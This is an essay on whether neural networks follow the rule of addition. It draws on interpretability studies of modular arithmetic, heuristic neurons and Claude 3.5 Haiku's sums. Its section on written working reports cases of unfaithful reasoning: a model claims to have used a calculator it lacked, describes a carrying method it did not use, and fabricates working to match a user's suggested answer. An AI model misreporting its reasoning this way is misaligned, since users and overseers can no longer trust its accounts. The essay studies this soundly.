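Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network does addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 makes 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others, as a partial table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

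The trained network converts each number n into an angle of 360° × k × n ÷ 113, where k is a fixed whole number. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two angles, and going past a full circle does the work of subtracting 113. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, so it needs an identity from trigonometry to combine them:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

One value of k that the network uses is 14, which turns 100 into 140.2° and 50 into 70.1°. The identity gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940), or about −0.864. This is the cosine of 210.3°, the angle for 37. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the angle of the sum. The gap for 37 is zero, so its score is 1. But 29 and 45 are only about 3° away and score 0.998, which is barely lower. The network therefore does the same calculation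 with four other values of k (35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and the next-highest answers, 21 and 53, score about 2.6.

If calculated perfectly, this method would never make a mistake, because the identity holds for all angles and, since 113 is prime, no two of the 113 numbers share an angle. But a pupil would add the columns, carry, and subtract 113 if necessary, and nothing in the network corresponds to a column or a carry.

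Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network and measuring its "loss", which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. The original loss was 0.00000024. When they replaced the network's final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss fell to 0.000000047. When they instead removed the parts of its activity that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing. So the formula accounts for the network's success, and small departures from it made the network slightly worse, as one would expect of a built-in rule with some interference.

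The network began to form a general method after about 1,400 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on new pairs rose only thousands of passes later, when training, which penalised large weights, had removed much of what it had memorised. A behavioural test in between would have suggested that the network was only memorising.

Because the researchers could test every pair, Kripke's sceptic could not appeal to untried sums. But a lookup table of all the answers would have passed the same tests, so the evidence that this network calculates comes from its internal workings.

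Other networks use similar trigonometry. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a network that adds by generating an image of the answer. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the component that moves information between positions in the text, can do modular addition without these trigonometric identities. Two networks can therefore learn to compute the same function in different ways.

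### A bag of heuristics

A network trained on only one kind of sum may be a poor guide to a model trained on general text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models of the second kind, including Llama3-8B, which processes each whole number up to 1,000 as a single unit. To find which components mattered, they ran a model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this changed the probabilities of the two answers, the component mattered.

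For each arithmetical operation, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or roughly 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough to produce the right answers. Most respond to simple patterns. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even or falls within a certain range. Each neuron has a small effect, and for 226 − 68 the effects add up to favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues could classify 91% of the important neurons by patterns like these. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models use neither a general algorithm nor a memorised list of sums.

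They then switched off the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and by less on other problems. Some accuracy remained, partly because several types contribute to each answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero. Pythia's heuristics built up gradually during training, and the researchers saw no sign of a different method that came first or took over later.

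Nikankin and colleagues also compared problems that Llama3-8B got right with problems it got wrong. The model had enough relevant heuristics for the problems it got wrong, but on average they gave the correct answer slightly less support. These errors are hard to describe as slips, because a slip requires a rule and something that interferes with applying it. The same process produces both right and wrong answers, and it sometimes gives a wrong number more support than the correct one.

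The researchers chose the list of patterns themselves and acknowledge that models reading numbers one digit at a time might work differently. A follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), found that neurons in three Llama models mostly kept the same heuristics whether a problem appeared in symbols, words or computer code. These heuristics therefore concern numbers and not just notation, which brings the models closer to meeting Bennett's unity condition.

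### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a single sum through a commercial model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Because a neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features activated which others, and checked the results by changing activity inside the original model.

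To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at once. One adds rough values, something near 36 and something near 60, and estimates a total of about 92. The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, and determines that the total ends in 5. The model combines the two results and outputs 95. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than five away from the true total, because only one number that close to the estimate has the right last digit.

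The last-digit path is a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also have. The model has no separate carrying step because its estimate of size accounts for the carry. This method is very similar to that of the imaginary gadget with a complete table for pairs of digits and a rough way of determining when to carry.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. When they suppressed those for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Both interventions changed the last digit but not the tens digit, as one would expect if the two paths are largely separate.

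The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no sum. In one, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. So this part of the model is more than a memorised response to problems written with a plus sign.

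The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced the sum in this conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of the method the model described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process. A model's correct statement of a rule is therefore poor evidence that it used the rule to get its answer.

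"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The 36 + 59 result is good evidence of how this model handles small sums, but little evidence of how it handles long ones.

### Later evidence for a more general method

Some results from 2026 make language models look more systematic. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this rather than count around a circle of twelve months, even though it represents months in a circular pattern. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of a single layer, help it add months, weekdays, hours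 and ordinary numbers.

These neurons also work with angles, but on circles that suit decimal numbers, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. The numbers 4, 9, 14 and 19 share a position on the circle with five positions but have different positions on the circle with twenty.

Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60% of cases, the model printed the hidden total from the month question, such as 14, or that total plus 100. It never printed a month. They did the same with month questions that the model had answered wrongly. In 63% of these interventions, the activity still contained the right total, such as 30 (10 + 20) when the question asked which month comes twenty months after October.

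This is better evidence of a slip than any score. In many of its wrong answers, the model had added correctly but then failed to turn the total into a month. Someone who saw only the wrong month might conclude that the model could not add.

The results do not entirely overturn those of Nikankin and colleagues, who regarded such circular patterns as only part of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues had to exaggerate the patterns about tenfold to control the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the network also matter. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that one model may contain both heuristics and exact computation. These studies used numbers only up to about 1,000, so they do not show that any of the models has a method for thirty-digit sums, where accuracy often collapses.

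Longer sums require the model to keep track of carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) argues that language models represent a carry as a continuous quantity and then round it, with some noise, to a definite value. Such a mechanism would go wrong mainly in borderline cases, where Bie and colleagues found many of the errors made by much larger models.

A network can learn a more explicit carry if its training encourages one. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. It used each space to store the carry for the next digit. The paper suggests that large models lack a systematic carry because their training data never forced them to learn one.

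Experiments that switch parts off can also mislead, because a network may be able to do the same task in several ways. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe twenty searches of the language model GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do a given task alone. The searches found several sets with little overlap. In other experiments, when researchers suppressed one component, others took over its work. So a component may normally contribute to an answer even if removing it changes nothing, and a set of connections that can produce an answer may not be the one the network used.

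### Whether written working produces the answer

Claude gave its account of carrying after it had answered, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and could help produce it. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and its internal activity matched the calculation it wrote down. In the second, asked for the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation.

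The third example asked the model to multiply the same cosine by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out the answer as 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its working to match. In the square-root problem, it gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

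Researchers can also test written working without looking inside the model. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several ways of changing the working to see what happens to the answer:

| Change | Result that casts doubt on the working |
| --- | --- |
| Ask for the answer with no working | The answer stays the same |
| Insert a mistake | The answer stays the same |
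| Reword it without changing its meaning | The answer changes |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | The answer stays the same |

A model may give the same answer after an inserted mistake because it noticed and corrected the mistake, as Tsui found reasoning models often do. A model that can answer an easy question without any working may still use the working when it has some.

Another common test puts a hint about the answer in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models often base their answers on such hints without mentioning them. It also cites evidence that some models keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But the written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. An explanation that leaves out the hint is incomplete, but the steps it includes may still have contributed to the answer.

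No single figure describes how often written working is faithful, because this depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning (*Lie to Me*, 2026). The paper cites a comparison in which three reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though that study tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Barman and colleagues' test of the school method gives a clear example of unfaithful working, since most of Qwen3-32B's correct five-digit totals came with faulty steps.

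### Three standards for having a rule

Whether these networks contain the rule of addition depends on what we require. We might require an explicit statement of the rule, a circuit that computes the same function, or a circuit that computes it by the same steps:

| System | States the rule | Computes the function | Uses the school's steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored table of sums | No | Only by looking up answers | No |
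| Network that adds modulo 113 | No | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku on 36 + 59 | Yes | Exact last digit, estimated size | No |
| Child adding in columns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Being able to state a rule seems to be the wrong test of whether a system follows it. Claude could state the carrying rule but did not use it for this sum, and most English speakers use grammatical rules they cannot state. A statement of the rule matters only if it guides the calculation, as written instructions guide a child still learning to add.

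Requiring the steps taught in school is too strict a test of whether something adds at all. People have added with counters and abacuses, and Dennett's register machine adds by moving one unit at a time. Block made a similar point about intelligence. He imagined Martians who converse as well as people but process information very differently, and he thought it would be chauvinist to deny that they were intelligent. In his argument against the table machine, he required only that intelligent behaviour not come from certain kinds of process, such as looking up complete replies.

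The steps still matter for predicting mistakes. A pupil who has trouble carrying goes wrong in columns that add up to ten or more. If the modular network lost every value of k except 14, it would be most likely to confuse 37 with 29 and 45, an error that nobody would expect from a pupil. Following the carrying rule in particular means using its steps, which the modular network does not do.

Computing the function seems the best of the three standards for the wider question of whether a system adds, but it needs a restriction. A complete table also gives the right output for every input, so the standard must require a method that works out answers the system has not stored. The modular network meets this requirement, since it learned from 30% of the pairs and gets nearly all the others right. Its method works because angles add in the same way as numbers on a clock, which explains its correct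 answers to new sums. In this sense, the network can reasonably be said to behave as it does because of the rule, though this would not satisfy Searle or anyone else who thinks the network must also understand the rule.

By this standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a rule for the last digit of 36 + 59 and approximates the rest. The models that use bags of heuristics are closer to pure approximation.

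### Whether people also run on heuristics

An obvious reply is that human brains may rely on heuristics too. Many people work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, or by estimating the total and checking the last digit. If we still say that they are adding, finding heuristics in a model can't show that the model isn't adding.

Block considered an extreme version of this reply, in which people turn out to work like his table machine. He was not sure what he would say, but he might then have to admit that the machine was intelligent. He compared the question to asking atheists what they would say if they discovered that they were God. They can grant that God would exist in that case and still remain atheists. Block's answer works for the table machine, because there is no reason to think that people store complete conversations. It works less well for heuristics, which people certainly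 use.

Queloz and Beckmann accept that the brain does many things at once, but they argue that people's abilities tend to go together, so someone who can explain a subject can usually also make predictions about it and spot errors. They say language models more often have one of these abilities without the others, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that it had not used. This contrast is plausible, but one sum is weak evidence for it, because a person who rounded 59 up to 60 might also describe the school method if a teacher asked.

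A clearer difference is that an adult who uses shortcuts for small sums can switch to column addition for thirty-digit numbers, and the carries she writes down then determine the digits of her total. In Barman and colleagues' test, the carries Qwen3-32B wrote down mostly did not determine the digits of its total. A model whose written or internal carries did determine its digits would have the same ability as the adult, however many shortcuts it used elsewhere.

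Queloz and Beckmann would credit a model with understanding when it has a sound mechanism for the task, uses that mechanism when it should, and bases its answer on the result. If we apply this to rules, whether a model has heuristics matters less than which mechanism controls its answer. Llama-3.1-8B added correctly in many of the month questions it got wrong, but a later step determined the month it printed. People can also find the right total and then write down the wrong one.
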